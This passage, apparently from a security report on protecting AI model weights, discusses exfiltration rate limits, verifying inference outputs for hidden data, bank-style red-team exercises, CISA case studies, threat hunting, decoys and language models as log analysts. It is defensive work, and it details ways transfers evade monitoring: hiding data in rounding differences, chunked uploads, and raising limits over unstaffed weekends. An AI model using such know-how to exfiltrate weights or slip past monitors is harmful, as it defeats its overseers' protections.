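The comparison between rows is more useful than the percentages, because the daily chance of detection is a guess. If it were 1%, the thief's chance of finishing undetected in the compressed text-only case would drop from 83% to 15%, but with images it would still be 96%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how greater activity might raise the chance of detection, and 200,000 accounts under one thief's control might well attract attention. Still, adding images or audio to a service lets a thief take data out much faster, so a company that adds them should recalculate its limits. One remedy Brown and colleagues suggest is to keep the language model on separate machines from the systems that send finished images and audio to users.

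A company can also check its model's answers for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose logging every answer and rerunning a random sample on a separate, trusted server with the same model and random seed. If an answer has not been tampered with, the rerun matches it except for small differences caused by rounding. A thief who wants to avoid an alarm can therefore hide data only within those differences. In tests on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, the method limited the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic for the largest model. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

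That estimate is for the full terabyte. At 0.5%, up to 5 GB a day could still leak, enough to steal a 62.5 GB copy in under two weeks. Rinberg and colleagues note that if a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the end. That delay is more reassuring about industrial spies than about terrorists because, as Nevo argued, an old model can still help someone do something terrible.

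### What the calculation leaves out

The rate in the formula has to cover every route out of the company, including routes the company does not monitor. If a thief can copy the weights to an ordinary internal server or send them through a backup service, a rate cap on the original machines does not help. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server could stay under its own limit while the thief took the whole model within minutes, so the company also has to limit the total.

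Extra copies of the weights also make theft faster if each copy has its own network allowance. A thief who took a different tenth from each of ten copies at the same time would need only a tenth of the time. SL3 therefore requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy. Network limits don't prevent physical theft, because a thief can carry a drive out of the building. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude physical theft from their calculations.

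If an insider with administrator access can raise a software cap on his own, the transfer time can fall from weeks to minutes. At SL4, RAND requires a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other staff have time to object. Hardware limits are harder to change, but companies cannot yet buy a complete solution. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as something that needed to be developed.

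The time to detect is the most uncertain number in the condition. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for such times in a public database of breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact discovery time and only five had an exact time at which data first left. In all four incidents with both times, data left before anyone discovered the breach. In one of them, data left after two days and discovery took fifteen. The database contains publicly disclosed breaches, so it probably misses many attacks that defenders stopped in time. Even with better data, an average would be a poor guide, because a company whose median detection time equals the transfer time would lose the weights in at least half of attacks.

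### Why output limits need responders at all hours

Farhang and Grossklags open with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. Detection took almost no time, because he told ground control that he had taken over the plane. But the Swiss Air Force sent no escort, because it did not operate before eight on weekdays.

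Brown and colleagues' formula leaves out this kind of delay by treating a theft as over once the company detects it. If containment takes another *R* days, the thief only has to stay hidden until *R* days before the end, and the chance of success becomes

(1 − *p*)^(*T* − *R*).

If the company has a 50% chance each day of noticing the 3.7-day theft and responds immediately, the thief succeeds about 8% of the time. With the same chance of detection, the thief succeeds about 48% of the time if staff respond 63 hours after each alarm, which is the time from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

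A strict limit reduces the harm from such a delay. A thief who takes the 50 GB a month at a steady rate gets 4.3 GB over the same weekend, or 7% of a 62.5 GB copy. The limit protects only against removal of the weights, so an intruder could still misuse the model on the company's own machines.

People must also review changes to the limit. Suppose an attacker has taken over two engineers' accounts, and on Friday evening uses one to propose a higher limit and the other to approve it. RAND's 24-hour wait gives the company until Saturday evening to object. If nobody reviews the change before Monday, the new limit takes effect, and at 10 gigabits a second the 62.5 GB copy leaves in 50 seconds.

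## Exercises in which a hired team attacks the organisation

A company can calculate how long a transfer of its weights would take, but it has to measure how quickly its own staff would notice one and stop it. It can do so by hiring a red team to attack in secret while the defenders go about their normal work. (AI companies also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model give harmful answers, which is a separate activity.)

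Financial regulators make large banks undergo these exercises, so they have published detailed rules for them. The UK has run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires these exercises. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the method, which follows the earlier TIBER-EU framework.

### How an exercise runs

Planning begins with a choice of attacker. Under CBEST, a specialist intelligence firm spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the bank, how those groups have worked in real cases and what they could learn about the bank from outside. It turns the findings into scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive, a method and a target. The EU rules require at least three scenarios, and at most one may rest on a speculative future threat. Without this work, a red team might use the methods it knows best,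 and the exercise would test the company against an attacker it may never face. Each scenario has "flags", which are specific objectives that the team tries to reach.

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, so the testers need legal authority before they start. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* tells them to get permission for every system they will test, to avoid breaching the UK's Computer Misuse Act. Safety rules also limit what they may do. Under the EU rules, testers may not deliberately interrupt critical services or enter systems outside the agreed scope. When the exercise ends, they must remove their backdoors and securely delete the passwords they collected.

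A small control team inside the company manages the exercise and can halt it. Almost nobody else there knows about it, and the participants refer to it by a code name. The European Commission explains that security staff who knew of a test would be more alert, which would change the result. Under CBEST, the control team consists of senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so they hear if the defenders catch the red team and can step in before someone calls the police.

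The covert attack lasts at least 12 weeks under the EU rules. CBEST suggests about 14 weeks for its whole testing phase, which also includes planning and review. If the attacking team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password or a network diagram, so that the exercise still tests the later defences. An assumed-breach exercise gives the attacking team an employee's account from the first day for the same reason. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating privileged insiders to test the controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner than at the edge.

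After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The EU rules give the red team four weeks to write its report and the defenders ten weeks to write theirs. Within the same ten weeks, both sides replay the attack together. For each step, they can compare when the attackers took it with when the defenders saw it, if they did. They also try attacks that the covert phase left no time for. The company then writes a repair plan that gives the root cause of each weakness and names someone responsible for fixing it. A later retest shows whether the repairs work.

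### A marker file beside the weights

Suppose a company wants to know whether a syndicate could steal its 1 TB model. It creates a file of the same size and stores it beside the weights, with the same permissions and monitoring. The file contains random data, so a leak would harm nobody. The red team succeeds if it gets 62.5 GB of the file, the size of the smallest useful copy of the model under RAND's assumptions, to a server that the control team owns.

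The company's ordinary programs should read the marker file as often as they read the weights. If only the red team reads it, the file becomes a honeypot, a decoy that exposes any intruder who opens it, and the defenders will seem better at detecting intruders than they are.

The exercise could use these scenarios:

| Attacker | Where the red team starts | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Outside, with emails to staff | Whether an outsider can get in, and who notices |
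| Intruder at a supplier | A maintenance contractor's account | How far a trusted outside connection reaches |
| Dishonest researcher | A real researcher's laptop, account and permissions | Whether anyone notices copying by someone with a right to read the file |

The control team might consist of the head of security, one executive, a lawyer and an engineer who knows the computing clusters. If the company rents its machines, their owner has to agree too. The rules would put the real weights and customers' data off limits and forbid interrupting a training run. They should also require the hired team to start copying on a Friday evening, so that the exercise tests the weekend staff.

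A strict output limit can make the full theft take longer than the exercise. With a limit of 50 GB a month, moving 62.5 GB takes about five weeks, which fits into a 12-week test. With a limit of 1% of the model's size a year, it takes six years. When the limit is that strict, the red team should try to raise it or find a way around it, and the company should count either as a success for the attackers.

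The control team also has to decide in advance what happens if the defenders notice the attack. The defenders should be free to lock accounts and cut connections, since their speed is part of what the exercise measures. The control team would intervene only if the defenders were about to shut down a training cluster or tell customers that someone had stolen the model.

### Five months inside a US government agency

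The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) describes SILENTSHIELD, an unannounced exercise at a large civilian federal agency that lasted about eight months in 2023. For five months the red team attacked covertly, imitating a state attacker, and for the last three it worked with the defenders. The red team's goal was to take over the agency's Windows network and find routes into other networks.

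The team got into some of the agency's servers through a flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. It told its contacts at the agency, who took more than two weeks to apply the fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. The team entered the Windows network separately, through a fraudulent email, and found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee. The file included the passwords of two powerful accounts, which nobody had changed in more than eight years. The team used them to take control of the whole Windows network and then reached a partner organisation. The exercise imitated a state attacker, which is more capable than the OC3 class, but a syndicate could have used the unpatched server and the old password file just as well.

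CISA reports that the defenders did not detect the team during these five months, although its own account includes several partial detections, none of which led to a full response. The agency's endpoint software caught some of the team's tools, including the program in the first fraudulent email, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators noticed strange behaviour on the servers and investigated for weeks without telling the security operations centre (SOC). The red team watched the investigation and reinstalled its programs elsewhere. Forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but it left out how far the team had spread.

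A bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. At that rate, a thief could move a 62.5 GB copy of a model in about eight afternoons.

The agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days. If an intruder stays for five months, the logs of the break-in may be gone before anyone investigates.

Once the red team had revealed itself, it withheld the names of its files and servers so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of finding it. The defenders wrote rules based on one captured program. The rules found several similar programs but none that used the team's six other toolkits. The agency's staff were used to catching their internal red team, and an attacker with different methods got past nearly all of their alarms. A company that hires the same testers every year could train its defenders to catch only those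 testers.

The joint phase brought improvements. Once staff began responding to endpoint alerts every day, they spotted new attempts at lateral movement. The agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts that programs use) and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch.

### A test with warnings on both sides

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, released in November 2024, describes another exercise, at a critical-infrastructure organisation that had asked for one. The exercise took about three months. The team first attacked the organisation's sensitive business systems covertly, then provoked the defenders to see how they would respond.

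The team sent fraudulent emails to 13 people, and one of them ran both attached programs. A security product the team did not know about stopped the programs and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then found a hidden entry point on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security test, and used it to get in.

Because the entry point was so dangerous, CISA reported it to the organisation. The defenders began to search their Linux machines, found much of the team's activity there and declared an incident a week later. One clue was a powerful access key that someone was using at unusual times and for unusually long periods. Over several weeks the defenders cut off most of the team's access, until it had programs running on only four machines. They missed the attack on the Windows network. About two weeks after getting in, the team took over a server that controls accounts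 across that network. The defenders also never detected the team on old machines without endpoint software.

Eventually the red team and its contacts asked the defenders to stand down and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. A real thief would not have given the warning that started the defenders' hunt, and could not have got them to stand down for the sake of an exercise. The result was neither a clear success nor a clear failure for the defenders. The red team reached some of the sensitive business systems but not the industrial equipment.

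CISA says it provoked 13 events in the second phase, but describes only 12. People at the organisation took some action in response to four of these, such as simulated ransomware. Software reacted to another four, such as the creation of new administrator accounts on individual computers, but apparently no person did. For the remaining four, the organisation reported no relevant response on the first attempt. These counts are approximate because the red team could not see everything the defenders did.

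In a small-scale version of the theft that worries AI companies, the team tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data, which a network filter probably blocked. The team then successfully sent the same data in 100 MB pieces. Hours later, the organisation blocked the receiving address and cut off the machine. A 62.5 GB copy of a model would take 625 such pieces. A response within hours would stop the transfer if it took five weeks, but would come far too late if it took 50 seconds.

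These reports do not show how often red teams succeed in general, because CISA chooses which exercises to publish, but they are consistent with its wider experience. CISA (2023) described an earlier exercise in which its team gained lasting access to a large organisation that CISA said had a mature cyber posture. In its November 2024 report, CISA says that in most engagements it is not unusual for its team to get into the directory that controls a Windows network, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that directory quickly.

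### What the bank tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial companies. Testers exploited badly tuned alarms, weak endpoint detection, poor inspection of network traffic and weak detection of data leaving the company. They also used passwords that staff had stored in spreadsheets and open folders, and exploited help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

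The findings suggest that even companies under close supervision can struggle to spot exfiltration. But the Bank does not report how many of the 13 had each weakness, how long detection took or how many flags the testers captured. An AI company therefore cannot use the results to estimate its own chance of noticing a theft.

The same companies rated their threat-intelligence work above target in every area. These ratings do not contradict the test results, because threat intelligence is only one part of defence, but they show why a company should not rely on its own assessment of its readiness.

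Many of the problems are old. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024) reports that the previous year's review also found continued gaps in basic defences. Carl Hunt, a consultant quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, was struck by how many of the issues had lasted for years. But the reviews may cover different companies, so they do not show that any particular company failed to fix what its testers found.

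Most of the method would carry over to AI companies, including the secrecy, the scenarios, the leg-ups and the joint replay, but the outside authority would not carry over automatically. In the EU, the authority must approve the scope and the attack plan before testing begins, and it receives the repair plan afterwards. The Bank of England follows repairs for six to twelve months or longer. Its guide also tells testers to report a bank that leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns the SOC or presses for a more favourable report. An AI company that organises its own exercise could do any of these without outsiders finding out.

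The EU rules call for testers with experience in financial services, but AI companies would need testers who understand large computing clusters and the software that trains models. The Bank can publish anonymous findings because it supervises many companies, whereas there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one had an embarrassing result.

### Four measures worth recording

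Time to first detection runs from the red team's first noticeable action until someone recognises an attack. The company should separately record when software first raised an alert, because the gap between alert and recognition shows whether the company needs better alerts or more people to read them. In SILENTSHIELD, an alert came as early as the first fraudulent email, but after five months the SOC did not appear to be investigating.

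Figures for detection time should include exercises in which the defenders never detected the red team. Suppose defenders notice the red team on days 2, 5 and 9 in three exercises, and never notice it in two others that last 90 days. Averaging only the three detections gives about five days, which overstates how well the defenders did. The median of all five exercises is nine days, and in two of them a thief would have had at least 90 days to work undetected.

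The share of attack steps seen shows how many chances the defenders had and used. A company can count the steps that its logs recorded, those that set off an alarm and those on which a person acted. By the last of these, the organisation in CISA's second exercise managed about a third of the 12 provoked events. A low share per step may still be enough to catch an intruder. If defenders have a chance *s* of noticing each of *k* steps, and the chances are independent, they notice at least one with probability

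1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each of ten independent steps, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one. Real steps are often not independent. The SILENTSHIELD team could read the agency's monitoring rules from machines it had taken over, so one mistake by the agency helped the team hide many later steps. Defenders who notice only the last step may also have no time to act.

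Time to containment runs from detection until the intruder has lost all access and cannot get back in. After a real attack, a company may wrongly believe it has removed the intruder. A red team knows which accounts and machines it still controls, so an exercise can reveal this mistake.

Repeat findings are weaknesses found in one test that attackers can still exploit in the next. CISA's second exercise included a small retest. The team created new accounts with control over the whole Windows network, and nobody noticed because the relevant alert was switched off. The organisation switched it on, the team repeated the step, and the alert fired. A good retest should also vary the attack, since the SILENTSHIELD defenders wrote rules that caught one toolkit and missed six others. The Bank of England asks companies to check that fixes reduce the risk, not just that they were made.

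### Automated theft attempts

Between exercises, engineers change settings, replace machines and switch alarms off. RAND's SL4 therefore includes constant automated attempts to get out of the protected area. A company at SL3 could run a simpler program that tries, several times a day, to send a small piece of the marker file out through each known route, such as the backup service, the internal messaging system or the servers that answer customers.

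For each attempt, the company would record whether a control blocked the data, whether an alert fired and how long a person took to respond. Staff would soon learn to ignore alerts from a test that runs on a fixed schedule, so the times should vary and include nights and weekends. Some attempts should also be ones that defenders cannot immediately recognise as tests, because they might otherwise write a rule that detects only the tests.

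The main benefit of frequent testing is that the company finds failures sooner. If a control can fail at any time, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly tests and 12 hours with daily tests. A daily test could find faults like the disabled alert in CISA's exercise. CISA recommends testing defences continually and on live systems.

But the program tries only the routes that engineers have given it, so it cannot test a route nobody has thought of. Ten thousand blocked attempts through the backup service are good evidence only about that service. Attackers could also use the program itself as a route, because it has access to the protected area and permission to send data out. It should therefore not have permission to read the real weights, and the company should monitor it as closely as any employee.

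### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five red teams try to steal the marker file and all of them fail. Let *p* be the chance that one such attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

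*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Exercises without a successful theft | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

For five exercises the limit is 45%. If the true rate were 45%, a company would still see five failed attacks in a row about one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate is likely to be 45%. Someone who began by treating every rate from zero to 100% as equally plausible would now expect about 14%, which is much more reassuring but still gives each attempt a one-in-seven chance of success.

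If "likely thwart" in RAND's definition of SL3 means that at least 90% of operations fail, a company would need 29 clean exercises to show this at this level of confidence. The Bank of England says the average CBEST project takes nine to twelve months, so 29 in a row would take 22 to 29 years. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide from DORA TLPT, gives three years as the longest interval the EU rules allow between tests. A bank that tested every three years would reach its fifth exercise 12 years after its first, and by then it would have replaced much of what the first one tested.

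The assumption that the exercises are independent is also generous, because five exercises by the same team using the same methods may provide little more evidence than one. Partly for this reason, the Bank of England strongly encourages companies to change testers between assessments.

No company can run enough full exercises to prove that attempted thefts rarely succeed, so it is more useful to record the steps within each exercise. Five failed thefts give the company five identical results, but those exercises may contain a hundred separate steps, and the company can learn which ones its defenders missed. CBEST, similarly, is explicitly not a pass/fail test.

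### Whether hired attackers are too weak

Unlike a criminal, a hired team cannot bribe employees, threaten their families or attack a supplier that never agreed to a test, and its contract ends on a fixed date. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and do not face some of the testers' constraints. It adds that information about internal networks is often the hardest to obtain legally and ethically. At the end of a CBEST exercise, testers must give their opinion of what they could have achieved with more time and resources.

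Supporters of red teams reply that inside access, which RAND's benchmark also requires, makes up for these limits. A team that is given a network diagram may know as much within a day as a syndicate would learn in two months.

The reply is convincing about time, but less so about methods. Giving the red team an engineer's account, for example, doesn't show whether the engineer would have taken a bribe. For an outside attacker, the chance of a theft is

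chance of getting the access × chance of reaching and removing the weights from there.

An assumed-breach exercise provides evidence only about an attacker's chance of completing a theft once they have access. If that chance is 45%, and a syndicate has a 10% chance of getting an engineer's account, the syndicate's overall chance of theft is 4.5%. A dishonest researcher who already has an equivalent account has the full 45% chance. The same exercise result can therefore be fairly reassuring about outsiders but alarming about insiders.

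Even with inside access, a red team is also less willing than a criminal to cause damage. A syndicate might crash a monitoring system to hide a transfer, while a red team has to leave it running. But a red team that is caught can often carry on after talking to the control team, whereas a criminal may lose all his access and go to prison. The red team may therefore take risks that a careful thief would avoid, and so be easier to detect.

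A company should therefore record every leg-up, warning and forbidden method alongside the result. If a team starts outside, gets no help and obtains the marker file within 12 weeks, a syndicate with several months could probably steal the weights. If the team fails, a syndicate might still succeed by using methods the rules forbade.

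## Searches for intruders who have raised no alarm

Threat hunters assume that an intruder has got past the alarms and look for the traces he would have left. A company that wants to know whether a thief is already inside has to search, because a thief, unlike a red team at the end of an exercise, won't tell the defenders how he got in or what he reached.

### A hunt, step by step

A hunt starts with a hypothesis about what an attacker would do, specific enough that hunters know which records to check. They might guess, for example, that an intruder has taken over a researcher's account and reads the weights while the researcher is asleep. They would then search the weight storage's access records for reads by that account at hours when the researcher had never used the account before.

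The hunters next work out which logs would show this. The storage system's log lists which account read which file, when, and how much of it. Login records show which computer the account used, and endpoint software records which program read the file.

They then write a query that lists every account that read the weights in the last 30 days at an hour of the day when it had not done so in the 90 days before. Suppose 50 accounts have access and the query returns seven.

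The hunters have to check the seven accounts one by one, and most will have innocent explanations. Three belong to researchers whose training jobs start automatically at night, two to engineers on night duty, and one to a researcher travelling in Japan. The seventh belongs to a researcher with no night jobs, shift or trip, yet it read parts of the same file at about 3 a.m. on eleven nights.

The hunters should first check quietly which program read the file and whether the data went on to another machine. They should not email the researcher whose account was used, because an intruder who controls the account could read the message, and if the researcher is the thief, it would warn him. If the hunters find no innocent explanation, incident responders take over and look for other accounts the intruder may hold before they lock the researcher's.

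If the search is useful, engineers turn it into a permanent alert. They run it over old logs to see how often it would have fired, then add exceptions for scheduled jobs and night shifts. Attackers can use any exception to avoid detection, so each one should cover a particular job reading a particular file rather than the whole account.

This hunt would miss a thief who works during the researcher's normal hours. Hunters therefore need other hypotheses, for instance that someone is reading far more of the weights than their work requires. Some searches are useful even when no intruder is suspected. At SL2, RAND asks companies to either block unauthorised copies of the weights or search for them regularly, because researchers may copy the files to other servers for convenience.

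### Records that must exist beforehand

Hunters can search only what the company has already recorded. After a hunt at a US critical-infrastructure organisation, CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG, 2025) recommended detailed logs from workstations, servers, network devices and security equipment. In the example, the hunters would need these records:

| Record | What it tells the hunters |
|---|---|
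| Reads of the weight storage | Which account read which file, when and how much |
| Login attempts | Which computer the account used, and whether someone had been guessing passwords |
| Full commands, including file names and destinations | What the account did with the file |
| Network connections | Where the data went next |
| Job schedules, shifts and travel | Whether there is an innocent explanation |

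An intruder with an administrator's password could delete the evidence, so CISA and USCG also recommend sending logs to a separate central system that attackers can't tamper with. RAND asks for a basic log of access to the weights even at SL1. From SL2, the logging system must accept new entries but not changes to old ones, and at SL4 the hardware must enforce this.

CISA and USCG say to keep logs for "an appropriate period" without specifying a length, but a company can work out a minimum. For hunters to examine every event at least once, the logs must cover the time between hunts plus the earlier period used for comparison. A company that hunts every three months and uses a 90-day comparison period therefore needs about six months of logs.

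Tracing an intruder back to the initial break-in may require keeping logs for longer. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise, the red team worked covertly for five months at an agency that kept logs for 60 to 90 days. The agency would have needed eight months of logs to see both the break-in and the 90 days before it. By the same calculation, the 14-month SolarWinds intrusion would have required 17 months of logs.

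Strict output limits further lengthen the period that logs must cover. A thief who can take only 1% of a 1 TB model each year needs about six years to collect 62.5 GB, and each month's transfer could look normal. Keeping every detailed log for six years might be impractical, but the company could keep a daily total of data sent by each account. For 100 accounts, that is about 219,000 numbers, which would fit in a small file.

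### A hunt that found weaknesses but no intruder

The organisation had invited CISA to find out whether an attacker had been in its network. Analysts from CISA and the Coast Guard searched its computers, network, industrial control systems and cloud services for traces of specific attack methods. They found no evidence of an intruder.

They did find several administrator accounts that used the same passwords across many workstations. The passwords never expired, and anyone who could open the account setup scripts could read them. With the organisation's permission, CISA used one of these passwords to log in to a workstation and from there connect to another. An attacker could have done the same on any workstation with that account. Ordinary user accounts could also connect directly from office computers to the network that controls industrial equipment.

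CISA and USCG report that they could not carry out every search in their plan, partly because of missing logs. The workstations did not send their Windows event logs to the central system. The organisation did not record full commands, and it had not kept its logs long enough to examine past activity thoroughly. It also had no baseline of normal network behaviour against which to compare unusual activity.

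An attacker with one of the shared passwords could have moved between workstations by logging in normally, without malicious software, and the login records that might have shown this were missing. The hunt therefore provides some evidence that no intruder used the methods CISA could look for, but very little that no intruder used those passwords.

The hunt was still worthwhile because the organisation learned of a route that an attacker could have used and which records it needed to monitor that route. It could be certain of both findings and act on them immediately, although it could not be certain that there was no intruder.

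### How much a clean hunt lowers the risk

Suppose that before a hunt there is a 10% chance that an intruder is inside, and that the hunt would find 60% of intruders. The formula for a quiet year applies again, with 60% replacing the company's chance of noticing a theft. If the hunt finds nothing, the chance that an intruder is inside falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If the right logs are missing and the hunt would find only 5% of intruders, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

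A hunt may also find one kind of intruder more reliably than another. Suppose half of possible intruders use malicious software and half use stolen passwords, and the hunt finds 60% of the first group but only 5% of the second. If the chance of an intruder was 10% before the hunt, a clean result lowers it to about 7%. The chance that any remaining intruder uses stolen passwords rises from 50% to 70%, so the next hunt should concentrate on stolen passwords.

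Repeating the same hunt on the same logs adds almost nothing, because it will miss the same intruders again. A second hunt that also finds 60% of intruders, but whose misses are independent of the first hunt's, would lower the chance of an undetected intruder from 4% to under 2%. A company therefore gains more by changing the hypothesis or adding a new kind of record than by running the same query more often.

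The 60% itself needs evidence, which a red team can provide by leaving the traces of ten different intrusions and seeing how many the hunters find without help. If they find six, the best estimate is 60%, but with only ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The chance that an intruder is present after a hunt that finds nothing could therefore be anywhere from about 8% to just over 1%. These figures also assume that real intruders leave traces like the red team's.

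### Ten malicious events among ten million

When a hunt returns results, nearly all of them may be false alarms. Suppose the logs contain ten million events, of which ten are malicious, and a query wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, producing about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the query also flags all ten malicious events, only about one result in a thousand is real. Checking every result at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks.

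A query that is right about 99.9% of harmless events can still be useless if the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is very low. A low base rate also explains why staff start ignoring alerts, as they did in both of CISA's exercises.

Hunters can reduce false alarms by requiring two suspicious signs at once, such as an unusual hour and an unfamiliar program. If each sign appears in 0.1% of harmless events, and the two are independent, both appear in only about ten of the ten million. But the query also misses more malicious events. If each sign appears in 80% of them, both appear in 64%, or about six of the ten. The hunters then have about 16 results to check instead of 10,000, about six of them malicious. In practice, the signs often appear together for innocent reasons. For example, an engineer fixing an urgent fault at night may also run programs he rarely uses.

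Another remedy is to search a smaller set of more predictable activity. If 50 people have access to the weights and each uses it 20 times a month, there are only 1,000 sessions to examine, and the same 0.1% error rate gives one false alarm a month. Limiting access therefore makes hunting easier as well as reducing the number of people who could steal the weights. RAND applies the same idea at SL4, where every communication with the protected machines must fit a small set of known behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. Few companies could do this for office laptops, because people use them to browse the web and install programs.

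### The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi"

In 2023, a custom alert at the US State Department helped reveal an intrusion that Microsoft, which ran the email service, had missed. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group called Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The group used the key and a flaw in Microsoft's login system to forge the digital tokens that let people into their mailboxes. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce's.

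The State Department's security operations centre noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day it saw several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its staff had written to analyse a log of who had opened which mail items. The Department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence. The inquiry later recommended that cloud companies provide essential logs at no extra charge.

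The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the same rule had produced false alarms before. Staff investigated anyway, rated the case as moderately serious and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the intruders were using forged authentication tokens.

The rule was useful because it monitored what happened to the mail, however the intruder had got in. The forged passes made the attackers look like valid users, so a search for failed logins or malicious software might have found nothing. An AI company can likewise watch for unusual reads of the weights without knowing in advance whether the thief will use a stolen password, a zero-day or a forged pass.

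Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to China's government, was a state group and so more capable than the OC3 attackers considered here. A syndicate with the same access would have left similar traces in the mail log. But the alert came late. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. An alert after several weeks would be too late to stop a theft of model weights, which can take minutes.

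Once Microsoft knew about the stolen key, it investigated much as hunters do. It wrote down 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a dishonest insider and an attacker with a quantum computer, and assigned a team to each. The teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would now detect it. When the inquiry published its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

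### Decoys

A honeypot avoids most of the base-rate problem because no one has a legitimate reason to access it. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. If anyone opens the files, the security team gets an alert. Some harmless programs, such as backup software, may also open them, but the company can identify and account for those programs. RAND adds that most employees should not know which honeypots are in use or be able to look them up.

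A simple model shows when the many RAND experts who doubted honeypots might be right. Suppose an intruder finds the real weights and *D* identical-looking decoys, and opens them in random order until he reaches the real ones. The chance that he opens at least one decoy first is

*D* / (*D* + 1).

If intruders can't tell decoy weights from the real ones and open one set at random, one decoy would catch half of them and four would catch 80%. But an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account can see which files the company's programs load, and go straight to those. If 70% of intruders know where the real weights are, four decoys would catch only 24% of all intruders. A dishonest researcher who works with the weights every day would probably never touch a decoy.

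Decoys may work better earlier in an intrusion, when an outsider is still exploring. CISA and USCG warn that attackers search computers for scripts containing passwords. A company could leave a false administrator password in such a script and raise an alert whenever someone tries to use it. The attacker would have to decide whether to trust each password he finds, and the defenders might detect him before he gets near the weights.

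RAND lists honeypots at SL4, where they must be of high quality and closely monitored. A company that doubts their value can test its own by placing them before a red-team exercise without telling the red team. It should record whether the team touched a decoy and, if it did, whether that was before it reached the marker file. A decoy the team never touches might still catch a clumsier attacker, but it doesn't justify doing without another alarm. A lack of decoy alerts is also weak evidence that no intruder is present, because decoys can miss an intruder just as a hunt with poor logs can.

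### Language models as hunters

Language models can read logs far faster than people can, which makes them attractive for this work. Results of tests in 2025 and 2026 varied widely with how much information the model had at the start.

The best scores came from an exercise in which the questions already pointed to an incident. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs of two staged attacks, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and asked 31 questions about them. The models could search the logs and look up outside information such as the ownership of internet addresses. For 23 of the questions, they also received answers to earlier ones. After a wrong answer, they received a hint, which reduced the points available.

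Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 93.9% of the points. But the logs and questions had been public since 2017, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. Kassianik and colleagues therefore repeated the test without giving the models any logs or tools.

| Model | Question only | Question and earlier answers only | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
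| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without looking at any evidence, so its 93.9% overstates its skill as an investigator. Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing, because it scored only 14.6% from the questions alone and must have got most of its answers from the logs or its other tools.

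Weaker models often made more searches without getting better answers. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra searches often came after a model had missed an important field or failed to check a step. Scores also changed between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in a later run. That run came after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, but they could not say whether the verification caused the drop. A company that relies on a model for this work should therefore keep retesting it. Refusals were rare. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in five of 93 attempts.

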